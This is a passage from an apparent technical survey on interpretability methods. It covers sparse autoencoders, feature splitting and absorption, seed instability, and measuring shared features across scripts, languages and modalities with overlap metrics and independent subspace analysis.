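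Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, explain that sparsity also makes superposition reversible, so that under certain conditions an analyst can recover many sparse features from fewer measurements. The researchers also tested whether activations add up as the hypothesis requires. They added an image network's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum resembled the activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sum resembled the activation for the combined picture significantly more than the two single-object activations resembled each other. Adding the pixels gave no such advantage. This supports the claim that features add, though they would also add in a network with enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

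Two overlapping directions interfere more when the network uses them together more often. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features by multiplying three numbers: the overlap of their directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. The overlap of d₁ and d₂ is −0.5. If their features are active together on 1% of inputs, and the product of their strengths averages 4 on those inputs, the interaction is −0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = −0.02. If the features are never active together, the interaction is 0, whatever the angle between their directions.

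### Sparse autoencoders

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form of an SAE. For an activation x:

- **Encoder:** z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- **Decoder:** x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
- **Loss:** ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sparsity penalty)

The code z has one entry for each SAE feature, usually many more than x has dimensions, and σ is a nonlinear function that makes most entries zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. The classic penalty is the sum of the entries of z. (Many papers call SAE features "latents", but these have nothing to do with natural latents.)

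Suppose that x = (3, 4), the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions. Before σ, the three entries are 3, 4 and 5. The result then depends on the choice of σ:

| Choice of σ | Code z | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negatives to zero (ReLU) | (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 |
| Subtract 4, then ReLU | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
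| Keep values above 4.5 (JumpReLU) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| Keep the largest value (TopK, k = 1) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |

Subtracting a constant removes the weaker features but also shrinks the strongest one. JumpReLU avoids this by learning a threshold for each feature and leaving values above it unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values for every input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complicated inputs can have more active features than simple ones.

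The code (3, 4, 0) also reconstructs x exactly. Its entries sum to 7, compared with 5 for (0, 0, 5), so the penalty favours the single feature. The loss does not depend on what later layers do with x, so the sparser code may not match the network's computation.

Sparse codes tend to be easier for people to interpret. In a 2015 experiment described in Klindt and O'Neill's paper, people tried to spot an intruder among words that scored highly on one dimension of a word representation. They succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary representations and 71% with sparse ones.

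An SAE also captures only part of the variance in a model's activations. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on four language models of about a billion parameters each, and these explained between 81% and 87% of the variance. A higher-level representation could lie partly in the unexplained variance, and comparing SAE features would miss that part.

### Checking a label

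The most thorough check of what individual low-level features represent is still an early study of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of neurons that each seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. They looked at the images that activated each neuron most, then at images from across its whole range of activation. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. They traced the weights back to line and curve detectors in earlier layers, and finally wrote weights by hand that reproduced the detectors' behaviour.

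Later work shows why the strongest examples aren't enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), labels scored significantly lower on random text fragments than on a mixture that included the most activating ones, although SAE features still beat the alternatives. In the image classifier from 2023, labelling by example also became less accurate as the test images activated a direction less strongly. Ordinary sentences will often activate a feature weakly, so an analyst who compares inputs and counts every value above zero as "active" may find that two inputs share a feature whose label fits neither.

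Synthetic inputs help separate properties that occur together in natural data. If most curves in a set of photographs belong to wheels, researchers can use drawings of curves without wheels to distinguish a curve detector from a wheel detector.

Features can also be checked from the weights, without examples. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each SAE feature with the vectors that a language model uses for its tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The feature's encoder weights show which input tokens tend to activate it, and its decoder direction shows which output tokens it makes more likely. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

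About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed on the output side. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the early layers and over half did in the last. The trend was reversed on the input side. An analyst who checks only a feature's effect on the output could therefore dismiss an early feature that accurately detects a word. The percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but the trends remained when they varied the cut-offs.

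Liu and Deng also used ablation, which means setting a feature to zero and rerunning the model. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one of matched size that was active at the same position. Ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top token by more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. This is good evidence that the weights predict a causal effect, but Liu and Deng used the prompt that activated each feature most and did not test weaker activations.

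Nobody can check all 131,000 features in a dictionary as carefully as the curve detectors were checked, but if matched inputs share a dozen features, an analyst can check those that carefully.

### Splitting

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as a case where the specific features are active on almost entirely different inputs, but together cover roughly the same inputs as the general one.

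*A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting with a probe limited to k SAE features. The researchers trained such probes to recognise a word's first letter. When k rose from 1 to 2, accuracy barely changed for N but jumped for L, which indicates that "starts with L" had split.

Splitting can hide a real invariance. Suppose a network represents negation the same way in English and French, but the SAE has one feature for English negation and another for French. The matched sentences then share no negation feature. Splitting can also produce a false invariance if the test inputs are too uniform. When every sentence ends in a full stop, the full-stop feature is active for all of them and looks like a general punctuation feature.

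Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can reveal that a feature has split, but comparing features in pairs may miss it. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) work out an idealised case in which the fragments have the same direction as the original feature and are active on different inputs. They measure the similarity of two features' activations as the average product of the activations, divided by the square root of the product of their average squares. A fragment that accounts for a share s of the original's average squared activation has a similarity of √s to the original. Each of four equal fragments therefore scores √0.25 = 0.5, although together they reproduce the original perfectly.

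### Absorption

In absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases where it applies. In the toy dictionary, suppose (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for whatever else distinguishes the word "short". If the activation for "short" is (3, 4), the sparsity penalty is 7 with two separate features and 5 with the combined feature (0.6, 0.8). Training therefore favours an SAE in which "starts with S" is active for most words that start with S but inactive for "short". The feature for "short" still contains the information about its first letter.

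*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates how SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, scores absorption. If the main feature for "starts with S" is active on seven of ten such words and other features cover the remaining three, absorption is 30%. The criteria for counting a word as covered vary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as fully absorbed only if the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection onto a probe's direction for that letter. In *A is for Absorption*'s tests, wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, so a larger dictionary isn't necessarily better.

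An intersection of codes misses a general feature if that feature wrongly stays silent for even one input. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an "Asia" feature that is silent for India. An analyst who compares sentences about Japan, Vietnam and India would conclude that they have no "Asia" feature in common. Absorption can also make a feature look invariant to what it represents. If the analyst replaces "short" with "tall", the "starts with S" feature is silent both times, so it seems not to depend on the first letter.

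### Features that disappear in context

Adding a detail about an object can change much of its code, even when the object stays the same. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel", then added up to five compatible adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". They recorded the SAE features at the noun each time. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original features switched off, rather than all staying on alongside new ones, and more switched off as the number of adjectives grew.

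TopK makes some loss unavoidable, because once k features are active, each new one has to displace an old one. But Bolik and colleagues saw similar losses in other types of SAE, including one designed to reduce absorption, so neither TopK nor absorption fully explains them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in the same sentence at an earlier layer. An analyst who finds a feature that is active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel" should therefore check other layers before concluding that the network stopped representing the shovel.

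### Different seeds

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched features one to one between the two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

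By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. SAEs that used ReLU and the classic penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

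Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. A feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, though most reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model differed, the dictionary was smaller, and a match required only similar decoder directions. The unstable features were active less often and contributed less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing them barely affected either, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

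They also found that the unstable features together occupied much the same subspace in every run. The plane with three directions shows how this can happen. One run might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is then 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of only 0.5. No feature matches, but both sets span the same plane. If a higher-level representation varies within such a plane, a search over individual features may miss it in both runs, while comparing the planes would find it. A feature that matched inputs share in one run may also depend on how that run happened to divide up the space. Repeating the search with a second seed is an easy way to catch this.

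Whether two features count as "the same" also depends on the measure. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or have directions at right angles but always be active in proportion. They also propose a method that divides each feature's squared activation among its counterparts in the other dictionary. Both SAEs in one pair had a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 99% of the first feature's activation to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second's total, so the second feature covered considerably more.

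### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues give several models the same dictionary from the start, so they don't have to match features after training. They trained a shared SAE on versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. For half of the training, all four models jointly determined which features were active for a passage, and for the rest, a single randomly chosen model did. The loss also required each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

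When each model selected its own features, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of what the four separate SAEs explained. Activations of the same feature in different models were 1.8 times as correlated as in separate SAEs matched afterwards.

Joint selection can create a false invariance across models because it forces the same features to be active in all of them. An earlier shared-dictionary method, SPARC, explained 63% of the variance in Gemma 3 with joint selection but only 25% when it selected features using Gemma alone. For Ognev and colleagues' SAE, the two figures were almost equal, at about 82%. But their training still rewarded agreement between models, so the result shows that one dictionary can describe all four models, not that they learned the same features independently.

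### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Across a wide range of model sizes, these SAEs often scored about as well as SAEs for trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well automatic labels fitted the features. One likely reason is that text itself has plenty of structure. A random network still starts from the same vector whenever the same word appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word and a label can describe it accurately.

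This can produce a false invariance when matched inputs share surface features. An English sentence and its French translation may both contain "Paris" and "2024", so their codes would overlap even in a random network. Running the same comparison on a randomly initialised copy of the network shows how much overlap to expect without training. Only overlap beyond that level is evidence that training produced a shared representation. But discarding every feature that also appears in the random copy would go too far, because the trained network may well use a word's identity where the random copy only passes it along.

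## Comparing matched inputs to see which features they share

Two inputs nearly always have some active features in common. "The cat is asleep" and "le chat dort" may both activate a feature for sleeping cats, but they may also share features for short sentences or for text in general. We can't tell these features apart from one pair of inputs. Suppose a small network has five features: one for sleeping cats, one for dogs that are eating, one for English, one for French, and one that is active for every sentence.

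| | Sleeping cat | Eating dog |
|---|---|---|
| English | cat, English, sentence | dog, English, sentence |
| French | cat, French, sentence | dog, French, sentence |

The English and French cat sentences share both the cat feature and the sentence feature, so we can't tell from that pair alone which feature tracks the meaning. The English cat sentence and the French dog sentence differ in meaning and language but still share the sentence feature, so that feature doesn't track the meaning. Comparing the two English sentences shows which features sentences share when they have the same language but different meanings.

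A crossed design combines every value of the property of interest with every value of a nuisance variable. The matched inputs are pairs that share the property but differ in the nuisance variable, and unrelated pairs provide the baseline. The unrelated pairs should resemble the matched ones in everything else, such as length and punctuation. Real comparisons involve hundreds of inputs and thousands of features, so the analyst also needs a numerical measure of what the inputs share.

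### Firing rates on transformed inputs

*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) introduced an early measure that scores one unit at a time. A unit counts as firing when its activation exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the unit fires on 1% of random inputs. The invariance score is the unit's firing rate on transformed versions of the inputs that activate it most, divided by its firing rate on random inputs. A unit that fires on 40% of the transformed versions and 1% of random inputs scores 40.

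With the threshold at 1%, the highest possible score is 100. A unit with a constant output fires on everything, so it scores only 100% ÷ 100% = 1.

For natural images, the researchers used patches of video filmed at 60 frames per second and compared each patch with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. That is a twelfth of a second at most, so the test covers only small changes. In a two-layer convolutional network, the score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, and the score for shifts rose from 15.2 to 23.0. A score of 19.3 means that the units still fired on about 19% of the nearby frames. The convolutional network has some tolerance to shifts built in. In ordinary stacked autoencoders, which lack this tolerance, invariance increased only modestly over three layers.

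Goodfellow and colleagues scored whole networks by averaging over the best-scoring units. A network might use some units for an object's position and others for its identity, and a unit that represents position should fail a test of invariance to position.

### Overlap between sets of active features

Researchers usually compare whole codes with the Jaccard index, the number of features active for both inputs divided by the number active for at least one. If two sentences have 50 active features each and share 37, then 63 features are active for at least one of them, and the index is 37/63 ≈ 0.59.

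The index is lower than the share of features in common, which is 37/50 = 74% here. For two sets of equal size with an index of J, that share is 2J / (1 + J), so an index of 0.28 means a share of 0.56/1.28, or about 44%. If the sets differ in size, the index can't reach 1. For a sentence with 50 active features and one with 100, it is at most 0.5, even if the second sentence has every feature of the first.

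The baseline has to be measured on real inputs. Two sets of 50 features drawn at random from a dictionary of 65,536 would share 50 × 50 / 65,536 features on average, or about 0.04. Real sentences share far more, because some features are active much more often than others.

### One sentence in two scripts

Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. "Mačka spava" and "Мачка спава" are the same sentence ("the cat is sleeping"). Changing the script changes the tokens a language model receives but not the language, wording or meaning.

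*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares matched inputs to test how far SAE features depend on the written form. The test set has 30 triplets, each with an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Every sentence appears in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, which makes 270 sentences. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At three or four layers of each model, an SAE with 65,536 features encoded the activation at the last token, and Karne counted every feature above 0.1 as active.

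Averaged over models and layers, a Serbian sentence overlapped with other Serbian sentences as follows:

| Second sentence | Same script | Other script |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 1 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The overlap with an unrelated English sentence was 0.19. If the sets are the same size, the same sentence in two scripts shares about 73% of its features, compared with 44% for unrelated sentences in two scripts.

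Changing the script reduced the overlap slightly less than paraphrasing did. Changing both still left an overlap of 0.47, which Karne takes as evidence against memorisation, because a model will rarely have seen a sentence in one script alongside its paraphrase in the other. The two effects are not additive. Switching scripts reduces the overlap by 0.42 when the wording stays the same, but by only 0.07 when the wording has already changed, so no single figure describes the effect of script. This would be easy to miss without the crossed design.

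The averages also hide large differences between models. In this table, each Serbian figure averages the results for the two scripts:

| Pair | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
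| Unrelated, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, English | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In the smallest model, the feature overlap between a sentence and its version in the other script is 0.50, hardly more than the 0.48 between unrelated sentences in the same script. Changing the script reduces overlap clearly less than paraphrasing does only in models with at least 4 billion parameters, so the main result doesn't hold for the two smallest models.

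The third row shows why the baseline matters. The overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase in the other script is almost the same at every model size, but the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts halves as the models get larger. The gap between the two grows from 0.07 to 0.26, so the larger models' features distinguish much better between related and unrelated sentences.

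Reading only the last token may introduce a confound. The paper describes the two scripts as sharing no tokens, but both use the same full stop character. Neither the main text nor the appendix prints the test sentences or identifies their last tokens, so every comparison may have been between two full stops. If so, the shared punctuation would raise every figure, including the baselines. Related sentences could still overlap more than unrelated ones, because the activation at a full stop also carries information about the words before it. The difference between 0.58 and 0.28 is therefore better evidence of script invariance than 0.58 alone.

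### Changing the language as well

A follow-up by the same researcher is larger and adds Russian. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences. A language model wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian and Russian, and native speakers checked the results. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features. These are the average overlaps across its 62 layers:

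| Pair | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and unrelated Russian | all of these and meaning | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a sentence had about 22 active features on average. For sets of that size, an overlap of 0.39 means 12 or 13 shared features, and 0.13 means about five. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and declined towards the output. The general pattern also held in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama's overlaps were lower.

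This study also uses only the last token, and most of its published example sentences end in full stops. Karne tried two alternatives. Averaging over all tokens kept the comparisons in the same order but gave erratic results from layer to layer. Taking the maximum over all tokens pushed the overlaps close to 1, which made related and unrelated sentences indistinguishable.

Karne tested whether features shared by two versions of a sentence would also be active for a version in a third language, since the overlap of two codes doesn't show this. The test used features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". The next table shows how often these features were inactive for other versions of the same sentence.

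| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian Latin | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, which partly explains their lower rates. It doesn't favour either Serbian script over the other, though, and the gap between them at layer 53 can't be due to meaning. Karne suggests that features work less well for forms of writing that are rarer in the training data, as Serbian Cyrillic probably is. The "Olympic athletes" feature was active for a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

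Some of the misses are due to problems with the labels. When Karne checked 60 of them by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, something else must have activated the feature in English and Russian. A more general feature may also activate in place of a specific one, which counting features one by one would not detect.

### A contrary result from romanised text

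Other research on script seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied neurons and SAE features that are active mainly for one language. They measured how often each unit is active in each language, calculated the entropy of that distribution, and selected the units with low entropy, whose activity is concentrated in one or a few languages.

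Researchers identified sets of units for languages in their usual scripts, and again after converting the text to the Latin alphabet. The two sets for a language typically overlapped by less than 0.3. The romanised sets, such as the one for Hindi in Latin letters, also shared almost no units with the English sets. The overlap stayed low in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text reasonably well.

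The two results are compatible, because Verma and colleagues' selection removes the features that Karne's comparison is most likely to find. A feature for sleeping cats that is active in every language has high entropy, so it never enters the sets they compare. Their result shows that units specific to a language depend heavily on its script, but it leaves open whether the model has other units that don't depend on script. The inputs also differ, since both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, while automatically romanised Hindi or Chinese may be unusual input for a model, apart from the change of script.

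Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other languages with distinctive scripts, the sets of units for normal and shuffled text often overlapped by more than 0.7. Shuffling keeps the words but destroys most of the syntax, so these units mainly track the words or the script. This is a useful control for any comparison of matched inputs, because overlap that remains after the meaning is removed isn't evidence of shared meaning.

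### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Researchers can also look for features that serve the same purpose in several languages without translating any sentences. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used sentences in 23 languages, annotated for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. It studied Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, designed for these languages.

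For each property and language, they trained a probe on the activations of a middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output and kept the 32 features with the largest effects. If the Turkish and French probes for grammatical number depend on the same features, the model probably represents number similarly in both languages.

For some properties, the overlap between languages reached 50%, or about 21 shared features for two sets of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The amount of sharing was similar in the two models, which suggests that a model doesn't need balanced training data to develop grammatical features that languages share.

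As a baseline, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the multilingual features for different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, and found that 13.9% were shared on average. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, which makes sense because many languages mark them together, as in the French pronoun "il". An overlap of 40% between languages would therefore be weak evidence of a feature specific to masculine gender, since much of the overlap could come from features that respond to singular words.

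They also set features to zero to see whether the probes relied on them. In Llama, removing every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small group accounted for most of the drop. These results show what the probes use, but the model may use something else when it generates text.

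Brinkmann and colleagues trained the SAEs on mostly English text, which could inflate the overlap. An SAE with few features specific to Turkish has to represent Turkish sentences with features it learned from other languages. The researchers checked that the SAEs could reconstruct activations for other languages, but the overlap could still be inflated even if reconstruction is good. Repeating the comparison with SAEs trained on text balanced across languages would rule this out.

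### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in several languages, to complete a sentence about the opposite of "small". The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and led to a representation of largeness that the model then expressed in the language of the question.

The detailed analysis covers English, French and Chinese. The researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active for all three prompts. But only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every prompt, so the same active features can vary in importance between languages. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word for "large". The researchers also tested these roles by swapping features between prompts, as described later with the other causal tests.

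A broader comparison used paragraphs on many topics and Claude's French and Chinese translations of them. The researchers collected every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph and calculated the Jaccard overlap between its versions. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the start and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, and those in the middle were more general. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially clear for pairs with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

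Multilingual features still often had stronger direct effects on English output words than on their equivalents in other languages. This may be because English dominates the training data, but sharing itself doesn't seem to require a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the ratio of English to other languages in training and found shared representations even when no language was dominant.

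### Pictures and written words

Some representations respond to both pictures and written words. Concept cells are the biological precedent. Goodfellow and colleagues mention some that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported similar units in CLIP, a network the company had trained to match images with captions. One of these "multimodal neurons" responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and to images of the word "spider". The neuron is in the part of CLIP that processes images, so it received the word as pixels. It had become invariant to whether an image shows a thing or spells its name, but this doesn't show that CLIP's separate text network represents spiders in the same way.

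This invariance can also cause errors. When the researchers attached a handwritten label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. The writing in a picture is sometimes the most useful clue to what an object is, but at other times a network needs to ignore it to identify the object correctly.

### How overlap misleads

Features that are active for nearly every input can distort the comparison even when there is a baseline. Suppose that each sentence has 50 active features, and that it shares 37 with its translation and 22 with an unrelated sentence. The overlaps are 37/63 = 0.59 and 22/78 = 0.28, a ratio of about two to one. If 20 of the shared features are active for every sentence, removing them leaves each sentence with 30 features, of which it shares 17 with its translation and 2 with the unrelated sentence. The overlaps are then 17/43 = 0.40 and 2/58 = 0.03,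 a ratio of more than eleven to one. Comparing overlaps between layers or models can therefore be misleading if one of them has more of these common features.

A firing-rate score in the style of Goodfellow and colleagues handles such features better, because it divides by how often they are active across all inputs. A feature that is active for 90% of all sentences can score at most about 1.1. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* gives figures that allow a similar calculation for the features that an English sentence shares with its Russian paraphrase. At layer 16, these features were active for 85.2% of English paraphrases and 21.7% of unrelated English sentences, a ratio of about 4. At layer 53, the rates were 92.7% and 5.5%, a ratio of about 17. The layer 16 features stay active after rewording almost as often as those at layer 53, but they are much less specific to the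 sentence's meaning.

Translated sentences share more than their meaning. They contain the same names and numbers, which can produce overlap even in a random network, and they usually present ideas in the same order. Unrelated sentences usually differ in all of these, so the baseline doesn't correct for them. Machine translations may also follow the structure of the English more closely than a native writer would. In Karne's larger study, reviewers corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases, mostly because the meaning was wrong, although the corrections made no clear difference to the main results. The smaller study used Google Translate, and its checks used software, including a language model, rather than native speakers. Texts that people wrote independently in each language about the same event would avoid most of these problems, but their meanings would match less exactly.

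Inputs can also share features because they have the same format. Each version of the prompt about "small" has a missing word and ends with an opening quotation mark, so a feature for "a quoted word comes next" could be active in all three languages without representing oppositeness. A prompt for a synonym of "small" in the same format is a better baseline than an unrelated paragraph. Features that are active for the antonym prompts in every language, but not for the synonym prompts, are much stronger candidates for representing oppositeness.

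Unrelated sentences are also too easy a baseline for claims about the meaning of a whole sentence, because they differ in topic as well. A sentence about a skier and its Russian translation could overlap only because both activate features for winter sports. A stricter test could compare "the dog bit the man" with its French translation and with the French translation of "the man bit the dog". If the two overlaps are equal, the shared features represent dogs, men and biting, but not who bit whom.

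## Grouping low-level features by what they have in common

Two gratings with the same orientation may have no active feature in common, because one activates only simple cell A and the other only simple cell B. Comparing the gratings' codes therefore won't reveal the shared orientation unless the analyst treats A and B as a group. To find such groups, the analyst compares the features themselves.

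The quickest way to group features is by their labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, asked a language model to describe each of 36,864 SAE features from the small model SmolLM2. They turned the descriptions into vectors and drew a map on which similar descriptions are close together. The map makes a large dictionary easier to browse, but it shows only what the labels have in common. One category includes features for keyboard shortcuts, C++ type names and decorative arrows. Several labels in that category also mention double angle brackets, which the prompt placed around the active word in each example. The labelling model probably mistook this markup for part of the text, so some features may be neighbours on the map only because of the prompt's formatting.

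Grouping by activations or directions avoids this problem, though it has others.

### Pooling filters that are active together

Independent component analysis (ICA) represents each small image patch as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, chosen to make the weights as independent of each other as possible. When researchers apply it to natural photographs, the filters that compute the weights resemble simple cells. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) uses independent subspace analysis, a variant in which the groups of filters should be independent of each other but filters within a group may be dependent.

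A group's response is its norm, the square root of the sum of its filters' squared outputs. If sᵢ is the output of filter i, the method looks for the filters that maximise

Σ over patches Σ over groups log p(Σ sᵢ²), where log p(Σ sᵢ²) = −α √(Σ sᵢ²) + β

The innermost sum is over the filters in one group, and α and β are constants, with α positive. Maximising the expression therefore means minimising the sum of the norms. The method prevents the filters from all shrinking to achieve this by first rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance, then keeping the filters at right angles to each other and at length 1. With as many filters as dimensions, the squared outputs for a given patch add up to the same total whatever the filters are. The sum of the norms is smaller when one group accounts for most of that total than when several groups split it.

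Suppose filters A and B respond to a horizontal grating of phase φ with cos φ and sin φ, and filters C and D respond to a vertical grating in the same way. One patch in ten is a horizontal grating, one in ten is a vertical grating, and the rest are blank. Each grating has a random phase.

| Grouping | Norms for a horizontal grating | Average total per patch |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 1 and 0 | 0.20 |
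| A with C, B with D | cos φ and sin φ, ignoring signs | 0.25 |

The lower total identifies the right grouping. Ordinary correlations wouldn't identify it, because the outputs of all four filters are uncorrelated. But the squared outputs of A and B have a correlation of 0.29, compared with −0.07 for A and C. A and B tend to be active on the same patches, even though the sign of one doesn't help predict the sign of the other.

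In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer reduced 16-by-16-pixel patches of wildlife photographs to 160 dimensions and learned 40 groups of four filters. The filters in each group had similar orientations, bar widths and positions, but very different phases. Each group's norm is therefore selective for orientation, invariant to phase and tolerant of small shifts, like a complex cell. An earlier method had produced invariance to shifts only when consecutive patches came from nearby places in an image. Here, the patches came from random places, which shows that single still images contain enough information to form these groups.

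The objective has no term for phase, but the invariance comes only partly from the photographs. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* points out that models of this kind typically include a squaring step that resembles the standard model of complex cells. The researchers chose how to combine the filters, so the photographs determine only which filters belong together.

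The researchers also chose the number and size of the groups, so the method will return 40 groups of four even if the data contain no such structure. One check is to shuffle the filters between groups and see whether the total norm on new patches rises. Another is to test whether each group's norm stays constant when the phase of a grating varies but changes when the grating is rotated. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's second model, topographic ICA, avoids sharp boundaries between groups by placing the filters on a grid and pooling every three-by-three neighbourhood. Neighbours on the grid again had similar orientations and different phases.

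A group can pass the first check merely because its features often occur together. In photographs of buildings, horizontal and vertical edges often appear together around windows, so the squared outputs of their filters will be correlated. Pooling them gives a unit that responds to either orientation, whether or not later layers treat the two alike.

### Breaking features into shared parts

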